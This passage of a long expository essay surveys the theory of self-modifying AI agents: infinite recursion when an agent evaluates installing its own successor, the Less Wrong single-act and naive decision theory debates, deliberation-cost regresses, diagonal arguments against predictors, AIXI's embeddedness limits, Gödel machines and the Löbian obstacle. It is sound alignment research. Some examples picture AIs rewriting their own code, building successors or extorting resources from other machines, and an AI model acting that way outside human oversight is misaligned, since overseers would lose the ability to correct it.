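        return 1
    if option is "install q":
        next = choose(["make a part and stop", "install q"])
        return value(next)
```

The first few calls are:

```
choose(["make a part and stop", "install q"])
    value("make a part and stop") returns 1
    value("install q") needs q's choice, so it calls:
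        choose(["make a part and stop", "install q"])
            value("make a part and stop") returns 1
            value("install q") needs q's choice, so it calls:
                choose(["make a part and stop", "install q"])
                ...
```

The inner call to `choose` is identical to the outer one, so it must make another identical call before it can return, and so on without end. On a real computer, each unfinished call takes up memory, so the program would crash when the memory ran out. The recursion in case 2 ended because each call had one day fewer to consider, but here nothing decreases from one call to the next.

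If x is the value of installing q, and q will take the better of its two options, the recursion corresponds to the equation x = max(1, x). Every number from 1 upwards satisfies this equation, although the machine can never make more than one part. If `value` somehow returned 5, the machine would keep installing copies and make nothing.

If every installation has a 0.1 chance of breaking the machine, then x = 0.9 × max(1, x), which again has only one solution, x = 0.9. The machine should make the part now. Even with the factor of 0.9 added, the pseudocode would never find this answer, because it must finish calling `choose` before it can multiply the result by 0.9, and the calls never end. A programmer could avoid the endless calls by starting with a guess of 0 and applying the equation repeatedly. The first step gives 0.9, and so does the second.

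An infinite recursion in the calculation does not prove that the act has no expected utility, since in this example a different method of calculation finds the value. Yudkowsky's claim is right about a program that finds out what its successor will do by running it, when the successor is the same program with the same problem. It is too strong for every agent that considers replacing its evaluator.

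However, the term max(1, x) in this repair assumes that q chooses the better option, whereas the pseudocode was meant to determine what q's text would actually choose. Before the machine can use that term, it has to establish that q's text picks the best option, and q's text is the one it is running. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks how an agent with access to its own source code S should choose an output, and points out that "Run S" is not the answer.

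### Why an evaluator differs from a memory or a tool

Many changes to oneself are easy to evaluate. In *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification*, a mother offers to pay for your lunch if you make yourself so repulsed by eating animals that you become a vegetarian. She can tell if you are lying. You can compare the free lunch with the meat you would give up. Changing yourself to enjoy skydiving as well would not make the comparison much harder, because the two changes are mostly independent. According to the post, a change is harder to evaluate when it affects your system for modifying yourself.

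Suppose the engineer connects the humidity gauge to the workshop machine's existing evaluator instead of replacing the evaluator with a table. The machine would then make 2 parts on dry days and 1 on humid days, an average of 1.6. Without the gauge it averages 1.2, so the gauge is worth 0.4 parts a day. This calculation assumes that the machine will pick the best setting after reading the gauge, which is reasonable because the part of the program that picks the setting has not changed. The assumption is also reasonable if the engineer adds a memory, such as a record of last month's weather, or a better drill.

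But suppose the upgrade also rewrites the evaluator, and someone has typed "less than" instead of "greater than" in the line that compares the two settings. The machine now picks the worse setting every day. It uses the slow setting on dry days and the fast one on humid days, so it makes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 parts a day, half of what it made without the gauge. To foresee this, the old evaluator has to work out what the new code will do. It cannot assume that the new evaluator will choose well, because the upgrade may have broken the code that makes the choice.

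If the machine also uses the faulty line to evaluate later modifications, the damage can grow. The machine would reject good repairs and accept bad ones for the same reason that it chooses the wrong setting.

Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in an October 2013 discussion, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute, where he worked in 2006. He said that every self-modification is a potentially critical failure because it changes code, whereas learning happens within a defined set of algorithms. He was "basically happy" to put a vision system trained by statistical learning into a safe AI if the algorithm was well understood and made no policy decisions. He also did not care how a program found a proof, provided the program could not break out and do harm. He was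 much more worried about parts that control self-modification, where an error could distort the whole system's future purpose.

Two other participants had doubts about his approach. Dario Amodei thought that an AI containing an opaque vision module could probably come to understand the module and its limitations, and build similar ones. He asked at what level of a system its designers need to start thinking about overall goals. Jacob Steinhardt denied that people generally recognise reflection as an important problem in AI. He also argued that the human brain has no small computational core and makes almost no decision in a single place, which helps make it robust. Yudkowsky replied that people are not very self-modifying and cannot edit their own code.

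Steinhardt's argument is a fair criticism of the pseudocode, which puts the whole decision into one function. A single wrong comparison sign might do less damage in a machine whose choices come from many overlapping parts. But such a machine would still have to predict what those parts would do together after a change, which could be harder than predicting a single function.

### Choosing once and working back from the end

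In May 2011 a contributor to the discussion site Less Wrong, using the name snarles, asked why any of this requires a new decision theory. *Naive Decision Theory* (snarles, 2011) describes an AI that makes a single decision, at time zero, about which program to run from then on. The program can be no longer than a fixed number of bytes. For each program it could choose, the AI has a probability model of the universe at some distant date, such as ten billion years from now, and it picks the program with the highest expected utility at that date. That program may modify itself again, but the model is supposed to account for when and how it does so. snarles suggests that the AI avoids infinite loops by working back from the end of time.

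The proposal resembles Savage's idea of choosing one plan for an entire life, except that the plan is a program, which a computer will carry out.

This settles the first two cases in principle. If the chosen program is a lookup table, the AI averages the results of the table's actions. If it is a maximiser that can install further maximisers, the end date provides the base case. The proposal avoids the problem of an endless future, rather than solving it, by measuring utility at a chosen end date. The choice of date can matter, since a program that spends ten billion years improving itself may look worthless on the chosen date and very good a little later.

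Case 4 depends on how the AI predicts what programs will do. Suppose the AI simulates every program on its list, and its own search program is short enough to be on the list. The search would then have to finish simulating itself before it could finish running. The post acknowledges that the AI would need a model that predicts a program's behaviour without simulating the program or even specifying it completely, and snarles wrote that this "seems like the hard part". The post assumes that such a model exists, although the model would have to supply the answer that the pseudocode could not compute.

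One commenter agreed that an AI following this method would turn itself into a stable and effective maximiser of its original utility function, but objected that the method is computationally impossible and cannot easily be approximated. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ candidate texts of just 100 bytes. Another commenter argued that allowing for more than one self-modification would make the use of resources grow at least exponentially. An AI that ignored the later modifications would have no guarantee of choosing the best program. A third commenter thought the post had described something a lot like AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which no computer can run.

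A contributor called cousin_it raised a different objection, which would remain even with unlimited computation. An estimate of what will happen can affect what the AI does and so make itself true. Suppose that, a million years ago, an alien AI predicted that people would build this machine and committed itself to a ruinous war unless the machine handed over 99 per cent of its resources. The new machine works this out when it starts and immediately gives up the resources. But the alien AI made the threat only because it predicted that the machine would give in, and would have had no reason to make it if it had predicted a refusal. Both outcomes are consistent, so consistency alone does not determine which estimate the machine should use, much as the equation V = V does not determine the value of V.

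The post had excluded such cases by assuming that no other agent in the universe can modify itself. snarles suggested to cousin_it that people would probably have one or two million years before meeting another such agent, so a naive AI could use that time to grow and work out a better decision theory. But cousin_it answered that an AI with this assumption in its code would not believe in other agents even when it saw them, and would keep building beautiful gardens while alien ships circled overhead.

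### An AI that acts only once

By then cousin_it had proposed a simpler design. *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*, which was online by March 2011, describes a computer inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Its program contains a model of the whole grid, including the computer, and can obtain its own source code, as Kleene's theorem allows. The program searches for proofs about what would happen to the grid if a particular register held a given value. It then puts the best value it has found in the register and halts. Devices attached to the register act on that value.

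That one act can be very complicated. If the program's goal is an empty universe, it searches for a value that makes the devices destroy everything, including the computer. Another example goal is to move an unknown pattern 100 cells to the right without changing anything else. The computer has no sensors, so it would presumably have to build something that has them. The act could also build another AI. In all these examples, cousin_it wrote, the computer's values remain stable even though it may destroy itself or use itself for spare parts.

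The design avoids the endless calls in the pseudocode when the machine makes its own choice. The program proves statements of the form "if the register holds 7, the grid becomes empty" without needing to know whether it will return 7, so it never has to run itself to find out what it will choose. Spohn's method, which calculates in a smaller model without the node for the present decision, has a similar effect.

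Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, pointed out that this works only because the problem defines the act as the result of a calculation that nothing can disturb. Nesov thought the stability of values became a more relevant question when an agent replaces its algorithm and has to evaluate the acts of a different agent. cousin_it replied that some undisturbed calculation is necessary at the start, but expected the program's first act to be building a better-protected AI with the same utility function.

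Nesov then generalised the idea by treating an AI as something that makes a single decision, which is what program to run next. Its designer only has to ensure that the next program is very good, but usually doesn't know whether the AI is strong enough to produce one. A slightly flawed successor may build another flawed program, and the errors can accumulate over trillions of steps. If, for example, each program has a one in a million chance of introducing a fatal error, the probability of no fatal error is about 37 per cent after a million steps and less than one in twenty thousand after ten million.

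The single-act design therefore handles a lookup table. It also handles a chain of maximisers with a last day, if the program can prove what each maximiser will do. Without a last day, the program needs a proof that covers an unlimited series of successors. cousin_it thought proofs would be enough if the AI knew the laws of physics perfectly, since a mathematical result is still true after a trillion steps. Nesov objected that such an AI might fill the future with machinery for solving problems and never reach a decision. The machine that installs a new copy of itself every day fails in the same way.

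Case 4 returns when the program the AI wants to build contains the same search procedure as the AI. The pseudocode shows why the AI cannot find out what that program will do by running it. The AI needs a general reason to trust the successor's choices, such as a proof that the search procedure is reliable, and this is where Löb's theorem becomes relevant. Another commenter on the post observed that the computer's values are stable because it never modifies itself without a proven plan, and that finding the plan and the proof "is left as an exercise for the computer".

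The idea came up again in *Friendly AI Research and Taskification*, a discussion in which Yudkowsky said his next theoretical task was a decision theory that could handle changes to the part of an agent that does the self-modification. In the same discussion, cousin_it suggested that treating an AI as a single act handles the stability of goals "pretty much automatically". The reply agreed with Nesov that cousin_it had avoided the issue in the hope that the AI would deal with it, without describing an algorithm known to do so.

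## Why more computing power does not remove the recursion

In case 4, a machine considers installing the program it is already running, which sets off an endless series of calls. No amount of computing power would make those calls return a value. More speed would help with one objection to snarles's proposal, that no computer could search so many programs, because that search is long but finite. Computation that used no time or other resources would also settle a regress that economists have studied since the 1980s.

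### Searches that are finite but too long

Chess is finite because its rules end any game that goes on too long without progress, so a program could find the best move by backward induction from the final positions. If each position offers about 30 legal moves and a game lasts 80 moves, counting both players, there are 30⁸⁰ lines of play, or about 10¹¹⁸. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ lines a second would need about 10¹⁰⁰ seconds to check them all, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

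The same method plays noughts and crosses perfectly in a moment, since the players can fill the nine squares in at most 9! = 362,880 orders. In both games, each step of the search leads to a position with fewer moves left, so the search reaches a base case and a fast enough machine would finish it.

### Paying for deliberation

Economists met a different regress when they stopped assuming that thinking costs nothing. Savage had already noticed it in 1954. He wrote that one could treat calculation as an act the person must decide on, but suspected this would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". In 1967 he pointed out that his theory requires someone betting on a remote digit of π to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

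Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) begins with Savage's question and gives an example. An agent can take either $100 or a gamble that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent can see the number but has not worked out whether it is prime.

Suppose the agent thinks the number is prime with probability 0.1. The gamble is then worth 0.9 × 200 = $180. If the agent tests the number first, it can take the $100 whenever the number is prime. This raises the expected value to 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 100 = $190 before the cost of the test, so the test is worth up to $10.

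The agent may not know what the test costs. If the cost is $2 with probability 0.8 and $32 with probability 0.2, the average is $8, and testing is worth 190 − 8 = $182. The agent could instead spend $1 to find out the cost, and run the test only if it costs $2. That plan is worth 0.8 × 188 + 0.2 × 180 − 1 = $185.40, which is better still. But the agent may also be unsure what it costs to find out the test's cost, and so on.

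Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser analysed the regress in 1988, and Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, gives a simple model of it. A firm chooses its output after it learns the wage rate e. A rule r gives an output for each wage, and U is the firm's profit. At level 1, the firm looks for the rule that maximises

U(e, r(e)).

But the firm pays programmers to work out its output. At level 2 it subtracts their pay, C₁, and looks for the rule that maximises

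U(e, r(e)) − C₁(e, r).

The calculation at each level leaves out the cost of solving that level's problem. For example, solving the level 2 problem also takes programmers, whose pay is counted only at level 3.

Mongin thinks an infinite regress is not enough to refute a theory, contrary to what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle assumed in 1949. Game theorists, for example, routinely suppose that all the players know the rules, that all of them know that all of them know the rules, and so on without end, and they can state this assumption without mentioning infinity. Mongin calls a regress harmless if it converges, which here means that every level beyond a certain point leads back to the same decision, and vicious if it never converges.

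In his model the regress can easily be vicious. Suppose a rule costs more if it includes more distinct decisions, and the best output is 10 when the wage is low and 6 when it is high. The level 1 rule is "10 if low, 6 if high". If the wage is low, the rule "always 10" gives the same output for less money, and if it is high, so does "always 6". Level 2 therefore replaces the level 1 rule. But the level 2 rule, "use 'always 10' if low and 'always 6' if high", also includes two distinct decisions, so level 3 replaces it for the same reason. The regress converges only if the best output is the same at every wage.

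Mongin points out that this result depends on the wage affecting costs at every level of his model, and that the regress would look completely different if it did not. A firm could also optimise up to some level and always keep the existing rule after that. This routine converges trivially, but it may be very inefficient and is no longer optimisation. Mongin accepts that his argument against optimisation is not an impossibility theorem.

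If the programmers worked for nothing, C₁ would be zero and the level 2 problem would be the same as the level 1 problem, so the regress would stop at once.

### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman thinks the regress has a solution even when deliberation uses up resources. He starts with a set of acts and an agent that is uncertain about them. The agent can reduce this uncertainty by computing, so its options also include decision procedures, which are plans to carry out certain computations and then choose an act based on the results. The agent is uncertain about these procedures too, so it has more to compute and therefore more procedures to choose from.

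Let U(O) be the agent's uncertainty about a set of options O, and let D(U(O)) be all the options it has once we include every way of resolving that uncertainty. Lipman looks for a set that satisfies

O = D(U(O)).

This set is a fixed point because it already contains every way of investigating its own members, so another level would add nothing. The agent then picks the option that seems best to it. Lipman argues that this step needs no further justification, since even an agent with badly mistaken beliefs does what it thinks is best.

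Adding one level for every whole number is generally not enough to reach a fixed point. A procedure might use a computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on through all the levels. Such a procedure does not belong to any finite level, but it is an option for an agent that faces all of them. Lipman therefore continues the construction through the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting past all the whole numbers. He proves that a long enough sequence always reaches a fixed point.

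The proof requires a limit on how much a single computation can reveal. Without one, for every set of states there would be a computation that determines whether the true state belongs to that set, so the agent would have at least as many options as there are sets of states. Georg Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members (a set of three states has eight subsets), so there would always be too few states to represent the agent's uncertainty about all its options. Lipman considers this a weak restriction because the limit can be a very large infinite number.

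He also assumes that adding options does not change the agent's view of the old ones. He thinks this is reasonable because the economist building the model adds the options, and the agent doesn't have to work through the sequence.

The theorem shows that a fixed point exists, but not how to construct one or how the agent's perceptions arise from the facts of the problem. Lipman remarks that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. His agent can still choose a procedure, because it acts on how good the procedure seems. The theorem does not give a machine a way to find out exactly what its own evaluator would do.

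In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) doubts that such models describe limited agents at all. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement might reasonably think about how to decide, and perhaps about how to choose a method of deciding. But Thorstad notes that each further level takes much more effort to solve and soon brings little benefit. As the levels continue to infinity, the hierarchy therefore looks less and less like the saver's actual problem.

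Fixed points also help with a related regress, in which an agent is unsure which decision theory is correct, unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. Trammell (2021) shows that under certain conditions this hierarchy converges to a definite value for each act in any finite set. Weaker conditions are enough if the hierarchy continues through the transfinite ordinals.

Lipman's regress, like Mongin's, disappears if computation is unlimited and uses no resources, because an agent that already knows everything its information implies has nothing to deliberate about. More computing power does not remove the recursion in case 4, because its calls were already assumed to use no resources.

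### A calculation with no first value

Suppose a computer runs the pseudocode from case 4 and doubles its speed with each call. The first call takes half a second to start the next one, the second takes a quarter of a second, and so on. After one second, the computer has started infinitely many calls, but none has returned a value because each is waiting for the next. A chess search can return a value because its deepest call reaches a finished game and passes the score to the call above, whereas the pseudocode has no deepest call.

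Mongin answers the objection that people cannot reason through infinitely many levels by suggesting that they could if the time per level shrank quickly enough. This works for his regress because the problem at each level depends only on the levels below it, so the firm can solve level 1 before it starts on level 2. It does not work for the pseudocode, where each call depends on the one after it.

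A starting guess, as in the repair to case 4, supplies the missing first value. But without the risk of a breakdown, the equation is x = max(1, x), so a guess of 0 gives 1 and a guess of 5 gives 5. The answer depends on the guess, even on an infinitely fast computer.

### The program that contradicts its prediction

The machine might avoid running q, the program it is considering installing, if it had a device that could predict what q will do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use thought experiments in which a researcher can perfectly predict an AI from its source code. They are looking for an idealised procedure for identifying the best decision and accept that nobody could run it, so the amount of computation the predictions would take does not matter to them.

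But no predictor can be right about every program that is able to consult it. The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose a predictor P takes the text of any program that chooses between two acts, "make a part" and "install a copy", and always correctly predicts the choice. P may be infinitely fast.
2. Write a program that obtains its own text, as Kleene's theorem allows, and gives that text to P.
3. If P predicts "make a part", the program installs a copy. If P predicts "install a copy", the program makes a part.
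4. Both predictions are therefore wrong. If P gives no answer, the program waits forever, and P has again failed to predict its choice.
5. So P cannot exist as described.

This is a diagonal program, named after the method Cantor used in his proof about subsets. The argument does not depend on P's speed or memory. P could still be right about every program that cannot consult it. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, the researcher writes to the AI but does not reveal the prediction, so the AI cannot use it to do the opposite.

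A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can determine whether any ordinary program will ever stop. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no ordinary program can do this for all programs. The calls in the pseudocode from case 4 never end, so the oracle would report that the program never stops. A machine with the oracle could conclude that installing this program would produce nothing, and make the part instead.

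However, this machine is no longer running the original pseudocode, because its new program consults an oracle. To evaluate installing a copy of the new program, it needs an oracle that also covers programs that consult oracles. But we can write a program that queries this oracle about whether that program will stop, and then does the opposite of the answer, so the oracle is wrong either way.

A stronger oracle could answer correctly for every program that uses only the first oracle. But by the same argument, it could not answer correctly for every program that uses the stronger oracle itself, and this limit applies to each stronger oracle after that. More computing power lets a machine predict more programs, but a copy of that machine has the added power too.

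An agent can have ordinary reasons to contradict a prediction about itself, even though a program that does so may seem contrived. If the man in Damascus could read Death's appointment book, he would go to whichever city the book did not name.

The workshop machine can end up in the same position. Suppose q consults P about its own choice instead of calling itself, and each installation also cleans the tools, which adds 0.1 to the value of the part if a copy eventually makes one. If P predicts that q makes the part, q expects its copy to make a part worth 1.1, which is more than the 1 from making it now, so q installs the copy. If P predicts that q installs a copy, q expects every copy to install another and no part ever to appear. Installing is then worth 0, so q makes the part. Either prediction is wrong, even though q only compares two numbers and picks the option with the larger one.

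The argument assumes that the device gives a definite answer, and reflective oracles escape the contradiction by randomising.

### The program that obeys its prediction

If we swap the two acts in step 3, we get a program that does whatever P predicts. Both predictions are now correct.

| Program | Act if P predicts "make a part" | Act if P predicts "install a copy" | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
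| Always makes a part | Makes a part | Makes a part | "Make a part" |
| Contradicts P | Installs a copy | Makes a part | None |
| Obeys P | Makes a part | Installs a copy | Both |

A prediction is correct if the program responds to it by doing what was predicted, which makes the prediction a fixed point. The first program has one fixed point, the second has none and the third has two.

For the obedient program, accuracy does not determine what P should predict. If P always predicts "install a copy", the machine installs copies forever and never makes a part. P is never wrong, so more computing power could not reveal a mistake. The designer of P would have to add another rule, such as choosing the correct prediction with the best result, and that rule would decide what the machine does.

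### AIXI as a test case

In his 2011 interview with Baez, Yudkowsky said that unlimited computing power would let very simple code behave rationally in large and important respects. He named Bayes' theorem for updating probabilities on evidence, Solomonoff induction for assigning the initial probabilities, with simpler hypotheses getting higher ones, and the expected utility formula for choosing between acts. He mentioned Hutter's AIXI as a formalism that combines all three. He did not claim that unlimited computing power would be enough for self-modification, which he said led to infinite loops.

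AIXI is a good test because Hutter defined it without regard to the cost of computation. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out the definition. At each step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. A hypothesis about the environment is a program that reads the agent's actions and produces percepts. In one version of the definition, a program that is ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit program. The total weight of a series of percepts, given a series of actions, is

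ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p that produce e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ.

If m is the last step, AIXI chooses the action aₜ that maximises

Σ over eₜ of max over aₜ₊₁ of Σ over eₜ₊₁ … max over aₘ of Σ over eₘ of ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) · (rₜ + … + rₘ).

This is backward induction again, and the recursion is well-founded because each choice has fewer steps left than the one before. No computer can evaluate the formula exactly, because ξ sums over infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will eventually produce the percepts. The formula still defines a best action, or several if there is a tie.

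Each "max" in the formula stands for a later choice by AIXI itself. This makes the recursion well behaved, but it also means that AIXI cannot represent installing a successor. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game by pressing buttons but does not believe the game is simulating them. Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. One of its hypotheses could describe a robot that replaces its own processor, but in the formula AIXI would still choose every later action.

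AIXI is also not among its own hypotheses. Its hypotheses are all the lower semicomputable environments, which are those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The estimates rise towards the true value, but their distance from it may be unknown. To choose between two actions, AIXI has to compare two values that it can only approximate in this way. If the estimates are 5.3 for one action and 5.1 for the other, the second may still overtake the first later. Choosing an action is therefore harder than approximating any one environment, so Wyeth and Hutter place AIXI at a harder level of incomputability than the environments it considers.

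This causes a problem when there are two such agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains another AIXI, the true environment is not one of the first agent's hypotheses. Theorems that assume it is one of them then no longer apply. A successor that ran AIXI would cause the same problem.

A diagonal program shows why we cannot add the predictor to the class of programs it predicts. Suppose a computer could calculate the probabilities that the weighted mixture of programs gives to the next bit of a sequence. We could then write a program that calculates these probabilities at each step and outputs the less likely bit. If this program is 1,000 bits long, the mixture includes it with weight 2^(−1000), so the mixture must give its output at least that much probability, however long the output becomes. But each bit has a probability of at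 most 1/2 given the bits before it, so the first 1,001 bits have a probability of at most 2^(−1001), which contradicts that minimum. The mixture's predictions are therefore not computable.

The same proof works if every program in the mixture can consult a halting oracle, so a predictor for that larger class could not itself be a program with a halting oracle. With a strong enough oracle, the class of hypotheses would include the original AIXI, but it would not include the new agent defined over that class.

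Wyeth and Hutter investigate a more direct remedy, in which the predictor treats the agent's actions as part of the sequence to be predicted. The agent's choices come from a process outside the class of hypotheses, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. In their simplest environment, the reward always equals the action, so the agent gets 1 if it outputs 1 and 0 if it outputs 0. Yet for some sequences of actions, the predictor never settles on this pattern, which a person would spot immediately. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they always add up to 1 solves the problem in deterministic environments. Nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose the actions that cause the failure, so the failure is weaker evidence against the remedy than it may first appear.

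### Where cost still matters

A limited agent can have trouble finding the best sequence of upgrades even where the recursion is well-founded. Suppose the workshop machine has 30 days left, can choose one of 1,000 upgrades each day, and the effect of each upgrade depends on all the earlier ones. There are 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ possible sequences. Backward induction defines the best one, but no real machine could find it by checking them all.

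Such a machine needs shortcuts, and an ideal solution would give its designers something to compare them with. Soares and Fallenstein argue that someone who cannot formally state what it means to find the best decision is probably not ready to design heuristics for finding it. The designers can state this for the 30-day problem, but for a machine that contradicts its own prediction, they would first have to decide what a correct solution is.

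Limited computing power is also a main reason for an agent to rewrite its evaluator, since an agent with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from a faster one. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of a version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles and can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. But they note that this agent is still computationally unbounded, so its treatment of recursive self-improvement is not clear. A real machine could gain much from a faster evaluator, but it would have to judge the new code with its existing, slower one.

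## Approving changes by proof, from 2003

A machine that cannot find out what a successor will do by running it can try to prove something about the successor instead. A short proof can cover infinitely many cases, so the machine might show that a new program is better than the old one without working out everything the new program will do. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber based the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003) on this idea. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

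### How a Gödel machine works

The machine starts with a two-part program. One part interacts with the world, using any ordinary method of learning or control, however poor. The other searches for proofs.

The proof searcher starts from axioms, statements it may use without proving them. They describe what each instruction does to the machine's memory, what resources computation uses, which inputs count as rewards, and whatever the designers know about the environment. They also include the rules of arithmetic and probability, the utility function and the full text of the initial program. The program can contain a description of itself because, by Kleene's theorem, it can rebuild its own text.

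The searcher looks for proofs by running small programs called proof techniques. The designers give each technique a probability in advance, and its share of the running time depends on that number. In phase i, a technique with probability P gets up to 2^i × P steps, provided P is at least 2^(−i). A technique that has probability 1/8 and needs 100 steps gets only 64 in phase 9, but finishes in phase 10, where the limit is 128. If a technique's probability is one in a million, the search can take on the order of a million times as long as the technique itself. The machine may later remove such delays by rewriting the searcher.

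A proof technique can also propose a new program. The machine runs the new program once the searcher has proved what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep the present program at time t).

The time t lies slightly in the future, because checking the proof takes time. If t has not yet passed, the machine waits until t and then hands control to the new program, which may overwrite all the old software, including the proof searcher.

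The right-hand side of the theorem covers everything the present program might do later, including finding a better rewrite. Suppose the workshop machine has 100 days left and makes 1 part a day. It has found a simple program that would make 3 parts a day and never change again. Installing any program takes a day, so switching now gives 99 × 3 = 297 parts. Suppose the axioms imply that no program can make more than 3 parts a day with the motor. If the machine keeps its present program today, it makes 1 part. At best, it then spends tomorrow installing another program and makes 3 parts on each of the remaining 98 days, which gives 1 + 98 × 3 = 295 parts. The machine can therefore prove that switching now is better without working out which programs it would otherwise have found.

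The pseudocode in case 4 never finished because it required calculating its successor's exact value. A Gödel machine only has to prove which of two values is higher. Schmidhuber's example is a change that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast. It may be easy to prove that the speedup justifies the short time needed to make the change, whatever the exact utilities are.

The proof is not always this easy. If the motor could make 4 parts a day, the limit on what the machine could achieve by waiting would be 1 + 98 × 4 = 393. That is more than 297, so the machine would need a different argument about what its search would find.

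### Optimal relative to the axioms

Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, meaning that it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is short because the target theorem already includes this comparison. He adds that a proof of usefulness covers every later rewrite that the present one leads to, so the machine doesn't need a separate level of reasoning about changes to its own method of rewriting.

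The result depends on the utility function, the initial proof searcher and the axioms. Suppose the designers wrote an axiom that the motor can make at most 3 parts a day when it can make 10. The axioms might still be consistent, but the machine would install the 3-part program and stop searching. To guarantee a good rewrite in the real world, the axioms have to be true as well as consistent.

Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine ignores any improvement that it cannot prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent formal system of the relevant kind leaves some true statements unprovable, so some useful improvements may have no proof. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry us, since people cannot do much either if no proof exists. But engineers often adopt a change because it did well in tests, and recent systems named after the Gödel machine do the same.

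The Gödel machine may replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one, so it would refuse a change like the pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. It may delete its proof searcher if the best policy is to repeat one simple action forever. Schmidhuber expects that in many cases it would keep searching for proofs and only speed up the search. If it keeps searching, the new program will make further changes based on its own proofs, and the old program has to decide whether to trust those proofs.

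### The exchange of October 2004

Yudkowsky raised this question on a mailing list in October 2004. He thought that before a Gödel machine could switch to a new verifier, the part that checks proofs, it would have to prove that whatever the new verifier accepts is true. His opening message cited Löb's theorem. Michael Roy Ames replied by asking what problem Yudkowsky was trying to solve and pointed out that people manage by accepting a reasonable level of doubt.

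Wei Dai thought that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the design. A new prover is meant to find the same theorems faster, so the machine only has to prove that the new prover will prove a theorem if and only if the old one would. Yudkowsky answered that doing the same thing faster is not always an improvement. If a program keeps pressing a button that gives it an electric shock, doubling its speed doubles the shocks. To conclude that a faster verifier is better, the machine has to assume that the present verifier works.

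As a possible repair, he suggested a separate test for changes to the verifier. A new verifier would pass if it accepted only what the old one would accept, whether or not those things were true. But some parts of the machine would then have to stay fixed, such as the connection between the verifier and everything else, and the machine could no longer judge every change by the same standard. He warned that he had not formalised the argument and that it might contain a catastrophic flaw.

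Dai thought a separate test was unnecessary. The designers could choose the axioms so that the only way to prove a new verifier useful was to prove that it accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, but faster. He conceded that such a machine would miss many improvements and could not correct mistakes in its axioms, such as a carelessly defined utility function.

Yudkowsky asked which axioms would let an agent approve changes to itself by proof. He could imagine proving that a shortcut always gives the same answer as a full search, but he did not know how to prove that a shortcut that works only some of the time is probably worth using. He had never come across a formal system for expected utility comparable to those for set theory and geometry. He also knew of no work on what he called "reflective expected utility", which would cover the value of a theorem prover that rewrites other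 programs.

A contributor to *AI reflection problem*, a later online discussion of the same question, correctly noted that the target theorem compares whole programs and doesn't single out the verifier. The machine therefore doesn't have to prove separately that the new verifier is reliable. But if the new program will act on whatever its verifier accepts, the machine can hardly estimate the program's utility without knowing whether those actions will be good.

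### Löb's theorem

Let S be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and write □P for "S proves P". If we trust S, we accept □P → P ("if S proves P, then P is true") for every sentence P. One might expect S to prove this too. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it usually cannot:

If S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

The proof relies on S being able to reason about its own proofs. If S proves a sentence, it can prove that it does so, and it can prove that whenever it proves both A and A → B, it proves B. The proof also needs a self-referential sentence L, which logicians construct in much the same way as Kleene's program that obtains its own text. S can prove that L is equivalent to □L → P.

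1. Suppose S proves □P → P.
2. If S proves L, it also proves □L → P, which is equivalent to L. It proves □L as well, because it can check its own proof of L. From these two theorems it gets P. S can carry out this whole argument, so it proves □L → □P.
3. By combining steps 1 and 2, S proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so S proves L.
5. S can check that proof, so it proves □L.
6. From steps 3 and 5, S proves P.

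If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then □P → P means that S is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why the agent cannot approve its successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, called the resulting difficulty for self-modifying agents the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the workshop machine adopts a setting only if S proves that the setting will not break the motor. It is considering a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same system S. By reading the new program's text, the machine can prove:

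If the new program adopts setting k, then S proves that setting k is safe.

To approve the program, it needs a stronger conclusion:

If the new program adopts setting k, then setting k is safe.

The missing step is □(k is safe) → (k is safe), meaning that if S proves setting k is safe, then k is safe. By Löb's theorem, S proves this step only for settings that S already proves safe. The machine could look for those proofs itself, but the purpose of switching to the new program was to find them faster.

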